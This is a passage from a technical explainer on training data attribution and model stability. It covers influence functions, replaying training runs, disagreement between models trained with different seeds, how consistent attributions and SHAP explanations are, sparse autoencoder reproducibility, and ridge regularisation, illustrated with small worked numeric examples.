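The matrix A and the column b = Xᵀy are sums over the training examples. To add an example (x, y), a program adds xxᵀ to A and xy to b, then solves Aw = b. The order of the examples doesn't affect either sum, so it doesn't affect the weights.

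Recursive least squares reaches the same weights without solving the system afresh. It stores P, the inverse of A, and makes two updates for each new example:

P ← P − PxxᵀP/(1 + xᵀPx)

w ← w + Px(y − xᵀw)

The second line uses the new P. It is the SGD update with the step size η replaced by P, a matrix that is computed from the data and shrinks as examples accumulate. Each update takes on the order of d² operations for d features, compared with d³ for solving from scratch.

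With λ = 1, the totals start at A = 1 and b = 0. If the point at 1 arrives first, w goes from 0 to 1/2 and then to 3/6. If the point at −2 arrives first, w goes from 0 to 2/5 and then to 3/6. Both orders end at 0.5 after one pass, whereas one pass of SGD ended at 0.44 or 0.52. The same property helps when the data are on separate machines. *DeepAFL* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method whose combined classifier equals one trained on all the data in one place, however the data are divided among the machines.

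To delete an example, the program subtracts its contribution from the totals. Removing the point at −2 from A = 6 and b = 3 leaves A = 2 and b = 1, so w = 0.5, the same value as training without that point would give. The program needs a copy of the example to do this, and rounding errors can build up over many deletions. Deletion changes only the totals, so if the features come from a frozen neural network that was trained on the same example, any effect the example had on that network remains.

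SGD keeps no such totals. In the pass that ended at 0.44, the update from the point at 1 was 0.2. Subtracting it leaves 0.24, but a pass over the point at −2 alone ends at 0.4, because its update is larger when w is still 0. Each example affects the updates from later examples, so removing one properly requires rerunning the rest of the training.

### Influence functions

Retraining a large network once for every example is far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect instead. The classic tool is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics. Imagine lowering one example's weight in the loss by a tiny amount and calculating how far the minimum moves, then extending that movement in a straight line until the example's weight is zero. The estimated change in the parameters is

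H⁻¹gᵢ

where gᵢ, the gradient, lists the slopes of the example's own loss in each parameter, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes its curvature.

For ridge regression (with the errors and penalty halved, as in the SGD update), H is A and gᵢ is −xᵢeᵢ, so the estimate is the exact formula without the division by 1 − hᵢ. Omitting the division makes little difference when leverage is 0.001, but the approximation is poor in the two-point example, where the estimated changes are −0.08 and +0.08 and the true changes are −0.1 and +0.4.

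*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method into modern machine learning. Its derivation assumes that training has found the minimum of a strictly convex loss. Logistic regression on handwritten digits meets that condition, and the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Koh and Liang also tested the method on a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps. When they removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and continued training from the existing weights, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

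Koh and Liang's best case for tracing behaviour to data is a logistic regression they trained on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They first deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten from the training data, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Reading the weights didn't help explain why, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated how much each training patient influenced the model's prediction for one misjudged child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

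Influence estimates matched the results of retraining less closely for larger networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the examples in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For a tiny network on a dataset of iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without. For ResNet-50, a deep image network, it was 0.22 on handwritten digits at the test image with the highest loss, and below 0.15 for both images tested from the much larger ImageNet collection. Weight decay did not always help. For ResNet-18 on one set of small photographs, the correlation was 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it.

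One problem is that a network's loss has flat directions, as the duplicated-feature model's loss did. Curvature is zero along a flat direction, so H has no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that the parameters then have no unique response to removing an example. The usual fix, called damping, adds λI to H. This works like a ridge penalty that pulls the parameters towards their trained values.

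Another part is that training usually stops early, which can reverse the sign of an example's effect even in the one-weight model:

| Method | w from both points | w without (1, +1) | w without (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact least squares | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Influence-function estimate | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| One SGD pass, point at 1 first | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| One SGD pass, point at −2 first | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

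During one SGD pass, w starts at zero and both points increase it, including the point at −2. At the exact solution, however, w is lower than it would be without that point. An influence function describes a training point's effect at the minimum, so it can be badly wrong about a model that has not reached one.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the mismatch comes from. They split it into five parts:

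- a retrained network starts from fresh weights, while the influence function starts from the trained ones;
- damping holds the parameters near their trained values;
- the trained network had not converged;
- the straight-line extrapolation ignores curves in the response;
- the program solves the equation for H⁻¹gᵢ only approximately.

The top three accounted for most of the gap in every network they tested, and all five were small for regularised logistic regression. They concluded that influence functions estimate how the trained network would change if it stopped fitting one example while its other predictions and its weights stayed close to where they were. For a simple network on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with this quantity, compared with 0.01 for retraining from scratch. This is a fair defence of the calculation, and the quantity is useful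 for finding mislabelled examples. However, it does not show how the network would have turned out without the example, as the closed form does for an exactly solved model.

The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice, but newer versions run on very large models. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, applied one to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Methods of this family score a training example by

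gᵀ(GᵀG + λI)⁻¹gᵢ

where g is the gradient for the prediction under study and G stacks the gradients of all the training examples. This is the ridge coefficient aᵢ with gradients in place of features. In effect, researchers explain the network by treating it as a ridge regression near its trained weights, and the explanation is only as good as that resemblance.

### Replaying one training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do not assume that training reaches a minimum. They argue that if training is random, nobody can predict from the data alone how a particular network would have turned out, because some of the variation comes from the seed. So they fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other source of randomness. The trained network then depends only on how much weight each example is given, and its derivative with respect to those example weights has an exact value.

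To find that derivative, their program works backwards through the training run. At each step, it calculates how much the batch's examples changed the parameters and how much that change affected the final prediction after all the later steps. In the SGD pass that ended at 0.44, the point at 1 added 0.2, and the later step at −2 multiplied any earlier change by 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. The point's effect is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which agrees with the table (0.44 − 0.40). As *GUILD* (2026) explains, storing every intermediate network would take too much space, so the program saves a few checkpoints and reruns the steps between them as needed.

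Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random groups of training examples, retraining, and measuring the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, the average correlation was 0.96 for a small image network, where the best earlier methods scored about 0.25. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, where the earlier methods did no better than chance. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the method still extrapolates linearly.

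These results weaken the claim that exact tracing needs a closed-form solution, or even training that reaches a minimum of the loss. But tracing each test prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, whereas one ridge fit can be used to trace every prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to cover many predictions at once. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not change the derivative abruptly. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't account for the data used in those steps.

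Other methods that follow the training path have similar weaknesses. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that most assume plain SGD, although nearly everyone trains with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Matching the formula to AdamW raised the rank correlation for the language model GPT-2 from 0.48 to 0.84. The remaining error grew with the step size and the number of training steps left. For the larger Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected method scored 0.67 at the smallest step size they tried and 0.28 at the largest.

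### Is repeatable training enough?

For a linear model with squared loss, a recorded SGD run gives an exact account of the labels without reaching any minimum. In the pass that visits 1 first, the final weight is

w = 0.16w₀ + 0.04y₁ − 0.4y₂

where w₀ is the starting weight, y₁ is the label at 1 and y₂ the label at −2. In the reverse order it is 0.16w₀ + 0.2y₁ − 0.32y₂. Each formula is exact for its own run, but they disagree fivefold about how much the label at 1 matters. Both also contain a term that belongs to no training example. This term fades with more passes here, but in the duplicated-feature model it never does.

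For a network, repeatable training guarantees that a true answer exists, because someone could delete the example and rerun the training. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can calculate the answer with less computation. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, November 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch alongside ordinary web text. Over a full run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. The common 32-bit number format only goes up to about 10³⁸, and about 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size in an otherwise bit-for-bit identical rerun removed the overflow, but the scores' rank correlation with the results of retraining was still only 0.22, and 0.17 with another seed.

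The method did work over short stretches of training. When Lee and colleagues traced only 100 steps from a saved checkpoint of a 152-million-parameter model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. This fits Ilyas and Engstrom's results, since they fine-tuned an already trained network in both of their language-model tests. So replay can show what the latest stretch of training did, but in Lee and colleagues' test it could not account for a whole run, even though the run was perfectly repeatable.

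Tracing a model's behaviour to its data in one training run may not show what the data does in other runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rank correlations between runs were at most 0.09. A block that helped in one run was almost as likely as any other to be useless or harmful in the next. The problem may be milder elsewhere. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tables of data, reports a stability of 0.85 for influence rankings of single training tasks across seeds and checkpoints. That figure measures how well the estimates agree with each other, not whether they match retraining.

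### Attribution over many runs

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that random starting weights and batches make even the true effect of an example vary, and recommends treating that effect as a distribution. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues built a theory on this idea in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), which studies how removing an example changes the distribution of networks that training could produce. In a small regression task, removing the example that most affected this distribution hardly moved the average prediction but made the runs disagree much more. This effect would not have been visible in a single run or in the average alone.

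They also proved that influence functions do not need a convex loss. Under some technical conditions, if the step sizes shrink suitably and training settles in a local minimum, the derivative through the training run approaches the influence function for that minimum, plus a remainder. The remainder lies along the flat directions and depends on the history of the run. In their test on the strength of concrete, the two calculations reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the remainder barely affected the predictions.

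They think the poor agreement with retraining that earlier studies found is largely noise. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution only slightly, so detecting the change takes many runs. Basu and colleagues had met this problem on ImageNet, where two more passes over the data, with nothing removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates this noise from the randomness in the attribution method, which researchers commonly reduce by averaging several sets of scores. Ridge regression has neither kind of randomness because its solution is unique.

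Neither approach covers a learner that influences its own future data, for example by choosing what to try next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one example then changes the examples that follow. In recursive least squares, too, subtracting an example from the totals gives the right model for the remaining data, but the learner might have collected different data without that example.

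### A complete list can still be useless

Suppose a model predicts the same rent for every flat, and least squares fits that number to 10,000 past rents. The result is their average. An exact account of how the training data produced it has 10,000 lines, each showing that one flat contributed a ten-thousandth of its rent. This account is correct, but it is less helpful than saying that the model predicts the average rent.

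Reading only the top of the list is enough when a few examples account for most of the prediction, as the four children did. When 10,000 examples contribute equally, the top ten account for only 0.1% of it.

Removing examples one at a time can also miss the influence of a group. If the training data contain the point (−2, −1) twice, least squares gives w = 0.556. Removing either copy changes w to 0.6, so each seems unimportant, but removing both changes it to 1.0, a shift ten times as large. The closed form can calculate this effect exactly by subtracting both copies from the totals, but somebody must first think of removing them together. With 10,000 examples, there are about 50 million pairs to try, and far more larger groups.

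Choosing sensible groups usually requires knowing something about the data. Lee and colleagues generated their arithmetic text in four formats, so they could delete one format at a time and continue training. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of text at random. Some of that drop may reflect the layout of the test, which matched the worked examples. Still, the result held over three seeds and is simple to state. By contrast, the scores of individual blocks averaged near zero, and their ranking changed from run to run.

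## How much do gradient-trained models and their explanations change from run to run?

In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the ranking of influential training text changed with the seed. The trained model can also change, in three ways that need separate measurements. Its parameters can change without affecting its predictions, as when u doubles and v halves in v·max(0, ux). Its predictions on particular inputs can change while its overall accuracy stays the same. An explanation method can also credit the same prediction to different features in two models. Experimenters measure these changes by repeating the training with different random choices while keeping the data and the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) fixed.

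### One bit against a new seed

Summers and Dinneen tested each source of randomness separately in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). They trained a 14-layer image network 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the starting weights. They then did the same for the order of the data, the random cropping and flipping of images, and the small numerical differences that a graphics-card library introduces to run faster.

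The networks' accuracy hardly varied, averaging about 90% on the test images with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. But any two of them gave different answers on 10.5–10.7% of the images, whichever source of randomness varied. That is more than half the roughly 19% expected if two networks were each right 90% of the time and made their errors independently.

Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They fixed every random choice, picked one weight in the first layer and moved it to the next number that the computer can represent, a change of less than a billionth. After three passes over the data, the altered network's accuracy was 41.27%, compared with 30.85% for the original. Both finished near 90%, but across 100 such runs the networks disagreed with each other about as often as networks from entirely different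 seeds:

| Network and task | Disagreement when all random choices vary | Disagreement when one weight changes by one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 18-layer network, ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Small language model, newspaper text | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.56% | 0.30% |

Only on the handwritten digits did the one-bit change have a clearly smaller effect than a new seed.

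Summers and Dinneen also ran the one-bit test on linear models with the usual classification loss, which is convex. The one-bit change altered none of the test predictions, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. This is good evidence for one premise of the case for exactly solved models, that a convex loss stops small differences in training from growing. It isn't evidence for closed-form solutions in particular, because Summers and Dinneen trained the linear models step by step.

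### When do the runs separate?

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training a small change matters. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and then trained both on the same batches in the same order. They then measured the loss barrier between the finished networks by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and recording how far the training loss rose above the line joining the losses at the two ends. In a convex problem, the loss never rises above that line.

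The model v·max(0, ux), trained on the points (1, +1) and (−1, +1), has two separate solutions with a barrier between them. The loss is 1 at both u = 1, v = 1 and u = −1, v = 1, but it rises to 2 halfway between them, where u is zero.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same size of change made 0.5% of the way through training produced a much smaller one. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which a change of size 10⁻⁷ led to barriers and different predictions if it came before a turning point early in training.

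Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes over the data and only then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. This does not necessarily contradict Kwok and colleagues' result, because they disturbed the network once and kept everything else the same, whereas Summers and Dinneen let new randomness enter at every later step. The two experiments also measured different outcomes, and networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual images. Probably the first moments of training determine which valley of the loss a network ends up in, and later randomness still affects where in that valley it stops.

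Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. The network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) fits both training points exactly. Swapping its two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, but halfway between the two versions both incoming weights are zero, and the loss rises from 0 to 2. Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for a reordering of the hidden units that would line up the two networks. The reordering they found did not lower the barriers, and they conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions. They concede that a better search might find one that does.

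Using wider, shallower networks or raising the step size more slowly at the start of training reduced divergence, but neither change removed it. Fine-tuning an image network that had already learned another task was generally more stable than training from scratch. For language models, more previous training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.

### Near-equal models that disagree

The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that perform nearly as well as the best one. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found that models in a larger Rashomon set often do not disagree more.

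They trained 100 networks for each setting on three tabular datasets and two image datasets. On the tabular datasets, accuracy varied more when only the starting weights changed than when only the data order or only the dropout (randomly switching off units during training) changed. On recordings of spoken letters, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6–1.8 percentage points for starting weights and 0.8–1.1 for dropout. Fewer of the networks with different starting weights therefore came close to the best accuracy, but the predictions of those that did often differed more on individual cases.

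No single source of randomness dominated the accuracy results on images, which fits Summers and Dinneen's finding. The small networks for tables seem to behave differently, possibly because they are stable enough to stay near their starting weights, so runs that share those weights end up alike.

### Do retrained models give the same reasons?

A feature attribution scores each input feature's contribution to a prediction. The simplest kind uses the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proved that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have completely different slopes, except close to the boundary between the classes.

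Suppose the inputs run from −5 to 5. One model's score is x, and another's is 10 − x for positive inputs and −10 − x for negative ones. Both models label positive inputs +1 and negative inputs −1. But at x = 3, raising x strengthens the first model's answer, where the slope is 1, and weakens the second's, where the slope is −1.

Black and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing 24 networks that differed only in their seed. For each test case, they counted how many of the five highest-scoring features two networks shared. As a baseline, they counted how many different test cases shared within one network.

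| Dataset | Top-five overlap, same case in different networks | Top-five overlap, different cases in one network |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27% | 20% |
| Seizure | 12% | 14% |
| Warfarin dosing | 67% | 37% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 55% |
| Adult | 83% | 46% |

On German Credit, changing the random seed altered the explanation almost as much as changing the applicant. On Adult, the explanations from two networks typically shared about four of the five features. German Credit has only 800 training examples, and for 57% of its test cases, at least two of the 24 networks made different predictions. On the other datasets, including two image collections, the figure was 4–10%.

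Slopes describe a model only close to a given input, so it matters whether a less local method changes less from run to run. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) used Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when its actual value replaces a reference value, averaged over every combination of actual and reference values for the other features. For the rent rule in the first section, with the average flat as the reference, a flat 10 square metres larger than average gets a Shapley value of 826 yuan for its floor area.

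For each of three credit and insurance datasets, Brunet and colleagues trained 100 models that differed only in their random seed. If an applicant received explanations from two of these models, the top three features had a 36% to 72% chance of differing, depending on the dataset and the reference values. This test is strict because a swap between third and fourth place counts as a difference. Reversals are harder to dismiss, and the chance that at least one of the top five features counted for the applicant in one explanation and against them in the other ranged from 0.6% to 20%.

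Agreement between models on a prediction did not reliably indicate agreement on the explanation for it. On two of the three datasets, the correlation between the two kinds of agreement was close to zero. On the third, explanations tended to agree less where predictions were less certain. A lender who checked only that two models gave the same decision could therefore miss differences in their explanations.

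Correlated features make explanations less stable from run to run. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. In one experiment, it compares 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds. The order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs. The least stable pair came out in opposite orders in 51% of comparisons between models, which is the rate when one feature ranks higher in 25 models and the other ranks higher in the remaining 25.

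Coarser explanations tend to vary less. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes. Four networks trained with different seeds agreed on the most important stop only about half the time, but they agreed on which broad family of features mattered most about 63% to 99% of the time, depending on the design. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) likewise found that correlations between the scores of image regions stayed stable across seeds, even though individual attribution maps can vary. A reader may therefore be able to rely on the finding that a picture's background matters, even when the exact pixels highlighted change with the seed.

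### Is the model changing, or the explainer?

Some of the variation in explanations comes from how they are computed, not from the model. A feature's exact Shapley value requires 2^(d−1) combinations of the other features, where d is the total number of features. For German Credit, which has 16 features, that is 32,768 combinations per feature. Software therefore samples the combinations, and usually fills in absent features from a small sample of the data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of retraining the model with the effect of rerunning SHAP, the most common software for estimating Shapley values, on an unchanged model.

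On datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, retraining generally changed the explanation more than rerunning the explainer did, but on datasets with about 45,000 rows, rerunning the explainer changed it more. In one test on the larger credit dataset, with the model and the applicant both fixed, two runs of SHAP ranked different features first 43% of the time. Brunet and colleagues avoided this variation by using the same samples for every model, so the differences they found come from the models.

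Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random sample with a summary of the data made by clustering. This made the explanations much more repeatable, but their top three features often differed from those obtained with the full training data. The more repeatable explanation was therefore not always closer to the one obtained with the full data.

A ridge regression avoids both sources of variation. Its weights are unique, and its Shapley values can be computed without sampling, because each one is the feature's weight times the feature's value minus its average. But this formula holds because the model is linear, so it also applies to a linear model trained by SGD.

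Ridge regression has a unique solution, but the data don't rule out other models. In the two-point example from the first section, the loss is 0.2 + 5(w − 0.6)², so every weight between 0.4 and 0.8 is within 0.2 of the lowest loss. Least squares always returns the centre of that range, while a short SGD run returns some other point in it. Brunet and colleagues worked out the corresponding region for ridge regression with many features. It is an ellipsoid centred on the exact solution and stretches further along the weights of correlated features.

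If the region includes both positive and negative values for some weight, that feature raises the prediction in some nearly equally good models and lowers it in others. This ambiguity comes from the data, so exact training doesn't remove it. Retraining a neural network with several seeds may reveal it, but a ridge regression gives the same sign every time it is solved, so the analyst has to look for the alternatives deliberately.

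### Do separately trained networks learn the same algorithm?

Two networks that give different answers on a tenth of images must be doing different calculations, but they could still be using the same method with different numbers, as two linear models with weights of 0.52 and 0.62 do. Researchers have to look at what happens between input and output to tell whether the methods differ.

Kwok and colleagues fed the same inputs to two networks and compared the patterns of activity in their hidden layers. They found that earlier and larger disturbances led to less similar patterns. This suggests that the networks process images differently, but comparing patterns cannot prove that two networks share an algorithm or identify the algorithms they use.

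Attributions are no substitute. Consider two small networks whose inputs are all greater than −10:

- max(0, x) + max(0, −x)
- max(0, x + 10) − 10 + 2·max(0, −x)

Both networks output the absolute value of x. For x = −4, the first computes 0 + 4 and the second computes 6 − 10 + 8. The first handles positive and negative inputs in separate units, while the second passes every input through and then corrects the negative ones. Their outputs are identical across this range, so their slopes and Shapley values are too. Networks that use different algorithms can therefore have the same attributions.

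Low agreement between attributions is also weak evidence. Apicella and colleagues warn that it does not establish that two models work by different causal mechanisms. A direct test would reconstruct the calculation inside each of many networks trained from different seeds and compare them. The seed experiments described here did not do this, so they show that the learned functions vary, but not how often the underlying method does.

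### Sparse autoencoders have seeds too

Researchers who want to look inside a language model often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits another network's internal activity into separately readable features. It takes a list of activity values h and calculates

z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ so that ĥ is as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, also called a latent, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction in the space of activity values. Ideally a person can describe what makes each feature active, such as legal citations or words for frequency.

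An SAE starts from random weights, so it too can come out differently on different runs. Experiments on this retrain only the SAE and keep the language model fixed, so they measure variation in the SAE rather than in the model it explains. Someone who used an SAE to study an exactly solved model could have the same problem.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order with different starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that write it back. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

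SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. The share of an SAE's features that appeared in no other SAE fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35% with nine.

Some of the features without a partner were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well where it would be active. The closest match in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. Anyone who relied on one SAE for a complete list of the model's concepts would miss features like this.

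Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's loss, which is not convex and has many local minima, but other design choices also matter. On GPT-2, ordinary ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the L1 penalty encourages sparsity by penalizing the summed sizes of the active features. TopK SAEs instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Both training problems are non-convex, so results can be made more repeatable without convexity.

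A small set of features is also easier to reproduce, though it describes the model's activity less finely. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports on an SAE with 15 latents, retrained with five seeds. On average, 93.3% of its features had a match in another run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each SAE's features reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the model and the SAEs were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions.

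Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable features, meaning those that kept reappearing from run to run. In a separate test, they switched off four times as many unstable features, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstructed activity and to the language model's predictions. Unstable features responded to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters more often than stable ones did.

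They also argue that the unstable features are often different ways of dividing up the same space. Three perpendicular directions illustrate this:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

Another set of perpendicular directions covers the same three-dimensional space:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67. At a matching threshold of 0.7, the two sets share no features, although both can represent the same things.

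Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs span similar spaces. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another. But by their measure, the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Because that space is so large, we learn fairly little about any one feature from the fact that the space recurs. The result supports trusting features that reappear across seeds and being cautious about the names people give to the rest.

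### What counts as the same model?

All these measurements depend on a decision about which differences matter. Two of Summers and Dinneen's networks count as the same if the test is 90% accuracy, but not if they must agree on every photograph. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, argues that such a decision is unavoidable because whether two trained systems are the same model is a matter of convention, not something anyone can discover by examining them.

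He argues that neither behaviour nor internal structure can settle the matter, because two systems that agree on every tested input may differ on the next one, and many arrangements of weights compute the same function. For example, reordering a network's hidden units rearranges its weights without changing its function. A similar ambiguity arises in principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset. It has an exact solution, but reversing the sign of any direction gives an equally good one.

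Glukhov asks people who compare models to say which standard they are using: the same behaviour within a stated tolerance and range of inputs, the same structure after a stated rule has picked one version from all the equivalent ones, or the same training process. The ridge penalty is one such rule for duplicated features, because it picks the solution that gives them equal weights.

Whether matching behaviour on a few inputs guarantees matching behaviour on all of them depends on how flexible the model is. If two linear models with d features and no intercept give the same scores on d inputs, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, then they have the same weights and agree on every possible input. So d tests can prove that two such models are identical. This works because the models are linear, however they were trained, and no such finite test exists for neural networks in general.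 The choice of standard for agreement is a convention, but once the standard is agreement on individual photographs, the 10.7% is a measured fact.

### Variation does not make a model unreadable

A network's weights are fixed once training ends, and the other networks that training might have produced don't make them harder to interpret. An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed network will reject a particular applicant doesn't need results from networks trained with other seeds.

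Variation matters when someone wants to apply a conclusion from one run to another. A bank that retrains its credit model every month can't assume that last month's explanation still applies, even if the new model makes the same decision. A scientist who uses a network to learn which measurements predict a disease needs to check whether networks trained with other seeds give the same result. An exactly solved model with a unique solution avoids this problem if the training data stay the same.

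Combining several neural networks can make their results more consistent without an exact solution, but it can also make the model harder to interpret. Black and colleagues had several networks vote and gave no answer unless the majority was statistically significant. With ten networks and two classes, at least nine had to agree. Groups of ten never contradicted each other on any test case, although they gave no answer for 29% of cases on German Credit and 3–6% on the other datasets. Averaging the attributions within each group also made the explanations more consistent. Summers and Dinneen found that averaging the outputs of 20 networks reduced disagreement on CIFAR-10 from 10.7% to 2.0%, but following the calculation then requires working through all 20 networks.

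## Does the best solution stay the same when the data change slightly?

Solving a ridge regression twice on the same data gives the same weights. But a training set is usually only one sample of the data someone could have collected, such as one month's loan applications, and a different sample would give different weights. If this sampling variation is large, the weights of an exactly solved model still contain noise, which comes from the data instead of the random seed.

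### Two features that nearly match

Suppose a linear model has two features and two training examples, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) and a target of 1 for both. Least squares without a penalty can fit both targets exactly:

w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + 1.01w₂ = 1

Subtracting the top equation from the bottom one gives 0.01w₂ = 0, so the weights are (1, 0). A reader would conclude that only the first feature matters.

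If the second target is 1.02 instead, the same subtraction gives 0.01w₂ = 0.02, and the weights become (−1, 2), so increasing the first feature now lowers the prediction. Each solution is the unique global minimum for its data, with a loss of zero, so every exact solver would find it. The prediction at (1, 1) is 1 in both cases, but the prediction at (1, 0) changes from 1 to −1.

For any targets y₁ and y₂, the second weight is 100(y₂ − y₁), so the fit multiplies any error in the difference between the targets by 100. If each target has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of w₂ is about 1.41. Unlike the earlier model with a duplicated feature, which had infinitely many best solutions, this model has only one, but that solution depends on a difference of 0.01 between two inputs.

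### What a ridge penalty steadies, and what it costs

Adding a ridge penalty makes the weights much less sensitive to the second target:

| λ | Weights if the second target is 1 | Weights if it is 1.02 | Predictions at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | 1 and 1 |
| 0.0001 | (0.598, 0.400) | (0.203, 0.803) | 0.998 and 1.006 |
| 0.01 | (0.498, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.507) | 0.995 and 1.005 |
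| 1 | (0.398, 0.400) | (0.402, 0.404) | 0.799 and 0.807 |

The cost is bias, an error that remains however many samples we average over. Suppose the labels are Xw* plus random errors that average zero, where w* holds the true weights. Substituting this into the ridge formula gives average weights of

w* − λ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹w*

If the true weights are (1, 0), ridge regression with λ = 0.01 gives (0.498, 0.498) on average. With label errors of 0.01, the penalty reduces the standard deviation of w₂ from 1.41 to 0.005. The average w₂ is almost 0.5 too high, but its mean squared error still falls from 2 to about 0.25. The penalty makes w₂ less accurate when label errors are only 0.001, because the mean squared error without it would be 0.02. If the true weights were (0.5, 0.5), there would be almost no bias. The penalty works like a guess that the weights are small and similar, so two steady, nearly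 equal weights may mostly reflect that guess.

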